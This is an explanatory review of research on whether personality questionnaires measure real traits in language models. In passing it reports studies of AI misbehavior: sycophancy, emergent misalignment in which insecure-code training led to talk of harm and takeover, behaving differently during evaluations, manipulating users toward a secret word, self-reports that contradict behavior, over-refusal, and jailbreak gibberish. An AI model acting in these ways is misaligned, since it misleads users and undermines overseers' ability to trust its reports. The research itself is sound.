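If models answered according to word meanings, they would give opposite answers to opposite items. Many models don't, and mean answers to forward and reverse items were positively correlated among Meyer and colleagues' 56 models. The scores of models that don't give opposite answers lack the human-like structure that the word-meaning argument is meant to explain. Something cruder than meaning, such as a response bias, explains their scores better.

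Yanitski and Westbury's results suggest another crude influence, negative phrasing. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" had a similarity of 0.63 on a scale where 1 means the same. On average, a forward item and a reverse-keyed item for the same trait were about as similar as two items for different traits (0.58 and 0.57). One of the five factors consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four different traits, apparently because they all describe the absence of something. In Peereboom and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT models, the largest factor also consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. The two studies used different questionnaires and models, so the resemblance is only suggestive, but negative phrasing may have mattered more than the trait in both.

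Text contains the information needed to recognize opposites. A different kind of model, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, gave the same pair of statements a score of −1.00, the lowest possible. A language model that answers opposite items the same way may therefore still encode that they conflict, but favor one end of the scale.

Even models that handle opposite items properly don't always show the structure that meaning predicts. Cutler and Condon's results would lead us to expect at least three separate dimensions, but in Zierahn and colleagues' survey of 244 models, four of the Big Five merged into one. Language might explain part of this, since Bouguettaya and Stuart cite a 2025 study by van der Linden and colleagues that found one large good-versus-bad dimension in internet text. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a result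 that is harder to explain this way. Across 45 questionnaire scores from many models, the main dimension grouped unlike things, with emotional overwhelm and friendship at work at one end and impulsivity and loneliness at the other. The researchers suggest that models differ partly in how willing they are to attribute experiences to themselves, a difference that similarity between the items would not predict.

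### What the argument leaves open

The same reasoning applied to people would not show that people lack traits. Suppose Anna answers 5 to "Start conversations" and 1 to "Keep in the background", while Ben answers 2 and 4. Meaning explains why each person's two answers fit together, but not why Anna's differ from Ben's. Without differences between respondents, there would be no correlations to explain. Romer and Revelle compare this to measuring the sides of many rectangles. Length and width are independent concepts, so we expect the measurements to be independent too, but that doesn't mean the rectangles have no length. In the same way, if some people really are friendlier than others, the meanings of the words imply that the friendlier people will be less hostile.

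Cutler and Condon found that trait words are organized similarly in ratings and in text, as the lexical hypothesis predicts. They distinguish this finding from Shweder and D'Andrade's claim. They think the variation in people's ratings that the text did not capture probably reflects personality, although differences in how raters understand the words could also contribute.

So the argument weakens the evidence for traits without showing that traits don't exist. Psychologists have other evidence for traits in people, such as links between trait scores and relationships, health or careers. Researchers need comparable evidence for language models.

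The argument also doesn't explain a model's level on a trait. In an example from *Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024), a review that strongly defends the semantic view, similarities between sentences show that "The lawn is wet" goes with "It is raining", but not whether it is raining. The review reports that researchers who knew a person's first four or five answers to a leadership questionnaire could predict the next 40 fairly precisely. They could not have predicted the level at which that person would start.

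The invented chatbot from the first section scored 4.5 for agreeableness. A chatbot that gave the reverse of each answer would be just as consistent and would score 1.5. Similarity of meaning doesn't favor either score, so something else must explain the 4.5. Zierahn and colleagues observed a shift towards desirable scores after post-training, which suggests that the assistant persona explains at least part of the score.

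### Separating meaning from disposition

One way to test the argument is to control for the similarity of the items. For each pair of items, researchers can calculate the correlation across language models, the similarity in meaning and the correlation in human answers, and then fit

*r*(models) = *a* + *b* × similarity + *c* × *r*(people) + error

If *c* is near zero, the models' scores resemble people's only as far as the wording accounts for. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) applied a control of this kind to software that scores clinical interviews against questionnaire items. The pattern of scores matched the wording more closely than it matched people's own answers, and the study's registered tests found no evidence, for any of the scoring methods, of a population structure beyond wording. The study did not examine the software's own personality, but the same control would work for that.

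Researchers also have to decide whether "wording" means an item's particular words or its meaning. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) removed repeated phrases, adjusted for shared words and had a language model write 30 paraphrases of each item. The semantic structure remained in all three questionnaires they tested, so it didn't depend only on repeated words. Because paraphrases change the words but keep the meaning, they can rule out the crudest text statistics, but they can't separate meaning from a disposition.

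The most informative items are those that correlate in people's answers for reasons their wording doesn't reveal. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms by Kojima and colleagues, in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording. If language models' answers also grouped these symptoms, similar meaning would not explain it. The cause still might not be a trait, because a model could have learned from its training text that people who sleep badly often have other complaints. Controlling for similarity of meaning can therefore weaken the case for a trait, but any structure that remains doesn't prove there is one.

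A stronger test would use behavior in situations that don't name the trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) checks whether models can tell what such measures are for. The study scores each item by how likely a model is to generate it. When four Qwen models had to match the items to 15 values and traits, they averaged only 0.06 to 0.11 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, where random guessing would give roughly 0.07. A model that doesn't recognize what an item measures can't easily adjust its answer to fit the trait's name. But poor recognition could also mean that the items are weak indicators of the trait, so they need separate validation.

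Word meanings still influence measures of behavior if a person or another language model judges the replies. A judge who finds a reply warm may also rate it as patient because the two words are related. Giving each reply only one label would repeat the mistake that Romer and Revelle found in the early behavior records. They described a better procedure in which each observer watches for only one kind of behavior and rates it continuously, without knowing how others have rated the rest. Researchers could easily do this with language models by using separate judges for warmth, patience and generosity. They could also use outcomes that need no judge, such as how much money a model concedes in a negotiation.

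## Do questionnaires measure how a model has learned to describe itself?

Word meanings can explain why a chatbot's answers are consistent with each other, but not why it calls itself sympathetic rather than cold. Post-training may have taught it to describe the assistant that way. If so, a questionnaire elicits that learned description, and the invented chatbot's score of 4.5 records what it says about itself, whether or not it treats people sympathetically.

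Developers can directly teach a model how to describe itself by including questions about the assistant in post-training and rewarding the answers they want. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) note in *Taken out of context* that training on human ratings rewards models for accurate statements about themselves. A model could also learn a self-description indirectly. If post-training rewards thousands of patient replies, and the model has already learned from ordinary text how patient people talk about themselves, the assistant becomes likely to say "I am patient". We would expect this if, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, post-training refines a character that the model presents to users.

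### Intention, description and behavior

A model's description of itself can match what its developers want but not how it behaves. Developers generally don't want a chatbot to abandon a correct answer just because a user objects. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would do this in each of a range of academic subjects. It predicted 0 percent for every subject, but its measured rate varied from one subject to another.

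A model's self-description can match its behavior without being based on it. For example, a developer might train a model both to be patient and to call itself patient. Researchers can learn more by comparing models that behave differently, or one model before and after its behavior changes, and checking whether the self-descriptions differ too.

### How answers change with post-training

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small base models with their post-trained versions. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

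The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than models without post-training. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ reliably. The analysis used the trait scores to predict whether a model had received post-training. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, so with the other traits held constant, a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that a model was post-trained by about 4.4. The paper also says openness was about 1.5 standard deviations higher in the post-trained models, but this kind of coefficient does not measure that difference.

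The answers also varied less, with variability falling by 40.0 percent for the Big Five and 45.1 percent for self-regulation, although the fall for agreeableness was not statistically significant. A model that has learned one description of itself should repeat it, so the fall is consistent with post-training having taught the models such a description. But post-training also teaches models to follow an answer format, which could reduce variability on its own.

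In the post-trained models, self-regulation scores rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism. In the base models, they were reliably linked only with conscientiousness and agreeableness. Han and colleagues consider the post-trained pattern more human-like. A simpler possibility is that some sets of answers were more flattering than others, since a flattering set would show high self-regulation, low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits.

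How favorably a model describes itself also depends on how many items it sees at once. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* reports experiments from late 2023 in which GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 when it received 20 items at once instead of one, while its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers even when it saw only one item. Reverse-keying every item reduced the shift by more than half but did not eliminate it, so a habit of agreeing cannot fully explain it. These models are old, but the result suggests that a model can describe itself in more than one way.

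### Do the answers predict what a model does?

Han and colleagues then gave behavioral tasks to 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- **Risk-taking:** the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would earn points and others would lose them.
- **Social bias:** the model matched names associated with different social groups to good and bad words.
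- **Honesty:** the model answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then stated its confidence again on review. The researchers scored the accuracy and the consistency of its confidence separately.
- **Sycophancy:** the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to agree with the user counted as sycophancy.

Research on people suggests how traits should relate to such tasks. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52 percent of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Only one model, Qwen3 235B, did significantly better than chance, with 82 percent of its associations in the same direction as in people.

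This is good evidence that the questionnaire scores don't have the connections they have in people. It is weaker evidence about lasting differences between models, because the researchers estimated the associations separately for each model, using variation across prompts, temperatures and runs. As with Peereboom and colleagues' repeated runs, this variation may be mostly noise, and noise would not predict behavior even in a model with stable traits.

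In the same study, prompts describing an agreeable character greatly increased self-reported agreeableness, but their effect on sycophancy was weak and inconsistent. Prompts describing a self-regulated character raised self-regulation scores without reliably changing risk-taking. In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, prompted traits carried over to social media posts. However, a post is partly a way of presenting oneself, unlike a choice about cards. It is also debatable whether an agreeable character should change its mind about a moral dilemma whenever someone disagrees.

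Part of the problem may be that the Big Five are too broad. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by the same group, reports that in people, correlations between broad traits and particular behaviors rarely exceed about 0.20. The researchers asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

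When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behavior on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, a test of social bias, models that stated a stronger intention to be unbiased showed more bias. Big Five scores had average correlations of at most 0.06 to 0.07 with behavior on the first three tasks, and none was reliably above zero.

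When intentions and behavior were measured in separate conversations, the link between them disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and social bias. A model that can see its earlier answers can act in line with them, so much of the 0.40 may reflect consistency within a conversation rather than a lasting trait. The links that remained are more promising as evidence of lasting tendencies, but they concern particular behaviors rather than broad traits.

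### A questionnaire written for language models

Human questionnaires might also fail because they ask about the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behavior that varies among chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 described a scenario with four possible responses. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, each time in a new conversation.

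Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five dimensions, which together used 100 of the statements. All five had an alpha of at least 0.93, and the structure was nearly the same in the two halves of the data. The models therefore differed reliably in how they described themselves. A general habit of agreeing was not a major problem for most of the dimensions, but boldness and verbosity had few reverse-keyed statements to guard against it.

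To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each request from every model, 2,500 replies in total. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three language models rated all 2,500. This design compares models with one another, so it tests for lasting differences between them more directly than the study by Han and colleagues does.

The people's ratings contained some noise, which limits how well even a perfect self-report could predict them. The highest possible correlation is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, so the limit is about 0.79.

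| Dimension | A high scorer, for example | Self-report and human ratings | Approximate limit | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Deference | withholds its own judgment | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | gives original, confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
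| Verbosity | adds preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between the chatbots' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Guardedness is the most informative mismatch because the human raters and the rating models agreed fairly well about which chatbots were cautious, but the chatbots' self-descriptions didn't reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. They also rated Llama 4 Maverick as much more guarded than it described itself.

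Verbosity did better, but its interval still included zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12). With only 25 models, some of them closely related, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship on any one dimension. With only 20 requests, some traits may also have had little chance to appear.

The rating-scale items and the scenario items about the same kinds of behavior ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. This result is harder to attribute to the choice of requests. A model's self-description may therefore be reliable only for one style of question. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that self-reports often failed to predict how 25 models ranked on four traits, even though it built its behavioral scenarios from the questionnaire statements.

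Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. This may mean that language models share an idea of a good assistant that human readers don't fully share. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one uncorrected significance test, but it is a reason not to validate a model's self-description using only other models' ratings.

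### A description of this model, or of assistants in general?

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's predictions about itself contain anything specific to that model. They used nine behavioral evaluations, including ones on demographic bias, misuse of tools and lying under pressure. For each situation, they measured how often a model behaved in a certain way and asked it to predict that rate. They then asked it the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations.

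| What the models saw | Answers about itself | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Answers about AI agents in general predicted a model's behavior at least as well as the model's answers about itself. Averaging several models' answers favors the last column, because it removes some of their errors. But even an individual model's answers matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own, with a difference in correlation of only 0.02. Frontier models were better at predicting how assistants behave in general, but not detectably better at identifying their own tendencies.

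The models had distinctive behavior that they could have known about. On the evaluations of whether agents follow a policy, up to about 97 percent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

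These results favor the assistant persona reading over the view that scores measure a disposition of the particular model. They also require the persona reading to allow for a self-description that is part of the persona but doesn't match how the persona behaves. A character in a novel, for example, can call himself brave and still run from danger.

### Models that report what they have learned to do

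The best evidence against this conclusion comes from experiments that change a model's behavior without teaching it a new description of itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as preferring a 50 percent chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one. The models could then describe their behavior, although in this case no training text had called them risk-seeking.

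Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced three of these experiments with open models. After training on risky choices, a Gemma model described its tendency toward risk in every response to questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. A Qwen model that had learned to write insecure code reported doing so in 85 percent of responses. In the third experiment, models learned to steer a user into saying a secret word, and later identified the word in 56 to 66 percent of responses.

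Adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of each effect. This suggests that one internal change can affect both what a model does and what it says about itself, as the dispositional reading requires. However, the change might only make words about risk more likely in any answer, without the model representing anything about its own choices. That explanation works less well for questions that ask for a number from 0 to 100. The patterns for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, so the results showed no sign of a general ability to describe oneself.

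Other training experiments suggest the same thing. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models that had become broadly harmful after further training described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back after later training made them safer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behavior.

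This ability is unreliable, though. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rose from 4 to 90 percent, but its score for stating the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model could still judge individual cases fairly well, so it mainly failed at listing its constraints when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), training made models better at predicting their own answers, but tests across models suggested that they had learned to predict behavior without gaining special access to its causes. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behavior also changed that behavior, so the model partly learned to describe how it used to behave.

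These findings are compatible with the weak correlations in ordinary assistants. The experiments usually produce a large, uniform change, such as making a model choose the risky option almost every time. Differences between commercial assistants are usually smaller and depend more on the situation. A self-description could reflect the large change and still be useless for ranking 25 assistants by caution, especially if their developers have all taught them to sound careful.

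### When a description changes behavior

A description can also come before the behavior it describes. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3, a base model, on statements about seven fictitious chatbots, including the statement that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. The researchers then told the model to answer a question as Pangolin.

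With 300 identical copies of each statement, the model performed the right tasks at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each statement, accuracy rose to 17 percent. The task was harder when the prompt named only Pangolin's fictitious maker, because the model had to connect two separate facts, and accuracy reached at most 9 percent.

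Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions of chatbots well, but they were much worse at behaving as described when playing a chatbot's role. If the same is true of an assistant's knowledge about itself, a questionnaire may mostly test recall.

Further training can strengthen this weak effect. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a small Llama model for positive film reviews, but gave ten times as much reward for answering in German, which the prompt did not mention. Models trained on documents about Pangolin soon answered in German 88 percent of the time, while models trained without them never found the larger reward. Marks and colleagues also describe a later experiment in which a Llama Nemotron model was trained on descriptions of itself adding a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations, and it began to do so. Training text can therefore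 help create the behavior it describes, and a self-description may become more accurate because the model has learned to match it.

### What a self-description can show, in models and in people

A stable self-description is good evidence of how a model presents the assistant in that format. If the description changes after further training, the training may also have changed the model's behavior, which gives developers a reason to investigate. Within a conversation, a stated intention may predict what the model does next. But these uses don't make a Big Five score a measure of how agreeable the model is in its work. Under the causal theory of validity, differences in agreeableness would have to cause the differences in scores, and for ordinary assistants the evidence points mainly to differences in learned self-presentation.

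Human self-reports have limits too. People flatter themselves, and their broad traits predict single acts poorly, so a low correlation between a model's extraversion score and its behavior in one card game is not surprising. Contreras notes that people's self-ratings agree best with other people's ratings on traits that are easy to see and not strongly good or bad. Verbosity, which is such a trait, was the closest match in the models. Guardedness is also easy to see, but post-training may have taught models to call themselves careful regardless of how careful they are.

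People can also remember how they behaved last week and what others said about it. A model answering in a fresh context has no record of its past conversations unless someone supplies one. When Blandfort and Pawar supplied such records, a separate model predicted the first model's behavior better than the first model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). A record of a model's conversations, read by someone else, can therefore serve the same purpose as the fraternity brothers' ratings in Cronbach and Meehl's example.

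## Do the scores belong to the model or to a character it plays?

When a chatbot answers "I sympathize with others' feelings", the word "I" could refer to the network that produces the text, to the assistant character that post-training shaped, or to whoever seems to be speaking in that one conversation. These three may have different traits. A gentle novelist can write a cruel villain, and we would learn little about the novelist from the villain's answers to a questionnaire.

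### A simulator and its characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a language model is a simulator and that the speakers in its text are characters it simulates. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. If a model is given text that reads like a script about a polite assistant talking to a user, it will likely continue with something a polite assistant would say. But its training text also includes novels, screenplays and interviews, so a different script can lead it to play a rejected lover or a rogue robot. The paper used this idea to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them in early 2023.

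Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre because it does not settle on a character in advance. When asked to think of an object for a game of 20 questions, a person would pick one and stick to it. A chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. (They allow that a model that writes hidden notes before answering could commit to one object there.) In their view, the chatbot's character is like the object. At any point the model has a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows it.

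Shanahan and colleagues add that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals. If they are right, the model has no agreeableness apart from that of its characters. However, they were writing mainly about base models, and their argument needs more support before it can cover a model whose developer has spent months training it to present one character.

### The score as a weighted average

The simulator view implies a formula for the score we should expect:

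expected score = Σ *p*(*c* | context) × *s*(*c*)

The sum runs over all the characters *c* that the model could produce, *p*(*c* | context) is how probable a character is given the text so far, and *s*(*c*) is the score that character would get. Suppose a prompt gives a probability of 0.6 to a kind speaker who would score 4.5 for agreeableness and 0.4 to an unkind one who would score 2.0. The expected score is

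0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.5

Neither character scores 3.5, and the replies would be a mixture of kind and unkind ones. Someone who read the result as a description of a lukewarm chatbot would wrongly expect lukewarm replies.

How this mixture appears in the data depends on the test format. If each of ten items gets a fresh context, each answer may come from either speaker. Most runs will then average out near 3.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. If the model answers the whole list in one context, its earlier answers become evidence about who is speaking. Say the kind speaker agrees with "Sympathize with others' feelings" 90 percent of the time and the unkind one 30 percent. After one agreement, the probability of the kind speaker rises from 0.6 to

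(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

and the expected score on the remaining items rises to about 4.0. A few more answers will usually settle the matter, so complete runs should cluster near 4.5 and near 2.0, with few in between. A model with a single lukewarm character would score about 3.5 in both formats.

Researchers need some check of this kind because, with suitable weights, the formula can produce any score between the lowest-scoring character's and the highest-scoring one's. A single score in that range therefore can't refute it.

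If one character has a probability near 1, the expected score is close to that character's score. This may usually be true of post-trained models. When Sühr and colleagues assigned no character, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time.

### Does unrelated text change the answers?

On the simulator view, anything in the context can change the weights, even text that has nothing to do with personality. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, tested this with an early version of ChatGPT. Their main experiments used questionnaires about values, one covering ten personal values such as benevolence and achievement, and the other covering six cultural values. They varied what surrounded each question:

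- a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes
- a Wikipedia paragraph about a genre of music
- a text format, such as a chat, a configuration file, or Python or C++ code

The topic of conversation and the text format each had a statistically significant effect on all 16 values, and the music paragraphs affected 13 of them. The researchers compared these shifts with the changes people go through in eight years of early adulthood and found that the shifts were often much larger. They concluded that it is a mistake to treat a language model as an individual, and proposed describing it as a superposition of perspectives. A perspective is broader than a character, since a machine-written log file has a perspective in their sense but no speaker.

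Some of the results fit the idea of shifting characters well. ChatGPT scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar, and a character who jokes is probably more indulgent than one who discusses grammar. Other results are harder to interpret. Benevolence scores fell when the question appeared as C++ code instead of chat. Perhaps the code made a less benevolent speaker more likely, but it may only have made different answer labels more likely, as the text-statistics reading would predict. The researchers' proposal fits both explanations because a perspective can be almost anything.

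Several of the same researchers then compared 21 models in *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024). Each model chatted briefly with a second copy of itself, which played a human user, and then answered the questionnaire on personal values. In one condition, the researchers assigned no character and measured how consistently each model ranked its ten values after chats on different topics. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.84 between topics. Every tuned model was more stable than its base version. For Llama 2 70B, the correlation was 0.17 before chat training and 0.47 after it.

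In the other condition, each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and 50 real people. The researchers checked whether the characters who scored highest on a value after a conversation on one topic also scored highest after a conversation on another. The best correlations were only 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, and stability fell as conversations got longer.

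The study measured stability differently for the default assistant and for assigned characters, so its results don't show that the assistant is about twice as stable. Keeping ten values in order is fairly easy, since almost any decent speaker puts benevolence above power, while keeping 60 characters in order on one value is harder, especially if many of them are alike. The improvement from base to tuned models is more informative because both were tested with the same measure. It suggests that post-training makes a model produce one speaker more consistently, although these models are now old and the study measured values, not traits.

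### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, build on the simulator view to explain what post-training does. In their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished chatbot behaves.

One way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would give that answer in that situation. Training on the answer should make the Assistant more like that character. This rule explains a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models also started talking about harming people or taking over the world. The only obvious link between the two behaviors is that someone who secretly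 plants security holes in other people's code is more likely than most to have bad intentions generally.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with a weight of 0.95 on the idea that the Assistant is honest and competent and 0.05 on the idea that it is malicious. It then trains on one example of insecure code.

| | Honest Assistant | Malicious Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 0.95 | 0.05 |
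| Chance of writing insecure code when nobody requested it | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Weight after training on that example | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Chance of writing insecure code when the user requested it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weight after training on that example | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last two rows correspond to inoculation prompting. Researchers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the user's message to ask for insecure code, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. An honest programmer might write insecure code on request, for example for a security class, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

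Training is not literally this kind of updating. Marks and colleagues think the strict comparison goes too far, partly because post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack. In one study, these made up less than 1 percent of the features.

Emergent misalignment matters for personality because the causal account of traits requires a single internal factor that influences behavior in many situations. Training models on one narrow task changed their behavior in unrelated conversations, as it would if the training had altered such a factor. An experiment in the previous section found that their self-descriptions changed too. If consideration for others works the same way, training a model to be patient with beginners should also make it more generous in a negotiation.

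But features that change together need not form a psychological trait. Marks and colleagues also describe models that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, because the training had made a nineteenth-century speaker more likely. A character in this sense is everything that tends to occur together in one kind of writer's text, including temperament, opinions, vocabulary and the date. So emergent misalignment is good evidence that a character's features change together, but weaker evidence that they do so along dimensions such as agreeableness.

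Chatbots also make claims that fit a human character much better than a computer program. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Probably no developer trained a model to make such claims. A model may draw on the same human characters when it answers personality questionnaire items about parties and household chores, in which case some of its answers describe people it has read about.

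### What the Assistant does not explain

Some behavior does not fit any plausible character. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, but its reply first called the equation wrong and then called it right. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to think of a character who would react to gibberish that way.

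Marks and colleagues answer that the model is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know that this is wrong. This explanation is reasonable for errors in arithmetic and spelling, but it also lets a defender of the theory blame almost any failed prediction on poor simulation.

A coin-toss experiment is harder to explain if all of a model's traits belong to the Assistant. Researchers wrote a user message saying that the Assistant would have to solve a probability problem about dice if a coin came up heads, or work out how to poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it also favored the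 result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each result about a 50 percent chance.

The Assistant isn't speaking at that point in the text, and the user has no reason to want heads, so a preference that developers presumably trained into the Assistant has affected what the model writes for someone else. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the network itself has acquired the preference or that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. Either way, the result gives a little support to the disposition reading, which needs a tendency to appear in more than one voice. It may be a special case, because developers train very hard against helping with mass poisoning, and nobody has shown that ordinary agreeableness carries over in the same way.

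The Assistant can disappear almost completely outside conversations. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's message, it continued with lines of technical data, as if the words were part of a programmer's notebook file, instead of writing a poem. A base model might do much the same.

Marks and colleagues do not know whether the Assistant character fully explains the model's behavior. At one extreme, the network could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it could have alien goals and use the Assistant as a mask, an idea researchers call the shoggoth, after a fictional monster. Between these extremes, post-training could create a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks.

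They illustrate this last possibility with a model that developers train to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to present a character who knows the results and lies. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it could switch from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Neither character would be lying then, but the system would still mislead its users. Both characters could score high on an honesty questionnaire, because the dishonesty would be in the weights *p*(*c* | context), which determine which character answers, and would not show up in either character's score.

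A simpler explanation is that the Assistant character accounts for nearly all of the model's behavior, since a model can easily satisfy post-training by playing a character it can already simulate. The researchers expect this argument to weaken if developers greatly expand post-training, though they had not noticed the Assistant becoming a worse guide to the model's behavior during 2025.

### A trait of one conversation

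In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes up the related question of what people are talking to when they use a chatbot, and argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), he considers the weights a poor candidate because they are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because one machine serves many users and a conversation can move between machines. A company can even switch models partway through a conversation, and the user can still feel they are talking to the same interlocutor.

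That leaves what Chalmers calls a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation so far from the step before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay, describes how he compares a thread to an Amazon shopping cart. The essay explains that the cart is a real and lasting object that a shopper can rely on, even though many machines around the world implement it.

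If personality belongs to a thread, one model has as many personalities as it has conversations. This fits chatbots that seem to develop a distinctive character over weeks of discussion with one user. It fits traits in the usual sense less well, because those should last for years and across situations. Two new threads of the same model also start with the same tendencies. Neither thread's history can explain this, so the tendencies must come from either the weights or the persona that developers trained into them.

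Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if observers can interpret its behavior as showing that belief, whatever is going on inside. This lets him avoid claiming that chatbots have real beliefs. We could define quasi-agreeableness in the same way, and then researchers could study considerate behavior without first settling whether a chatbot has a mind. But Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, because even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. Quasi-agreeableness would be equally easy to have. It could come from a disposition of the model, a trained persona or a passing role, so finding it wouldn't help us choose between them.

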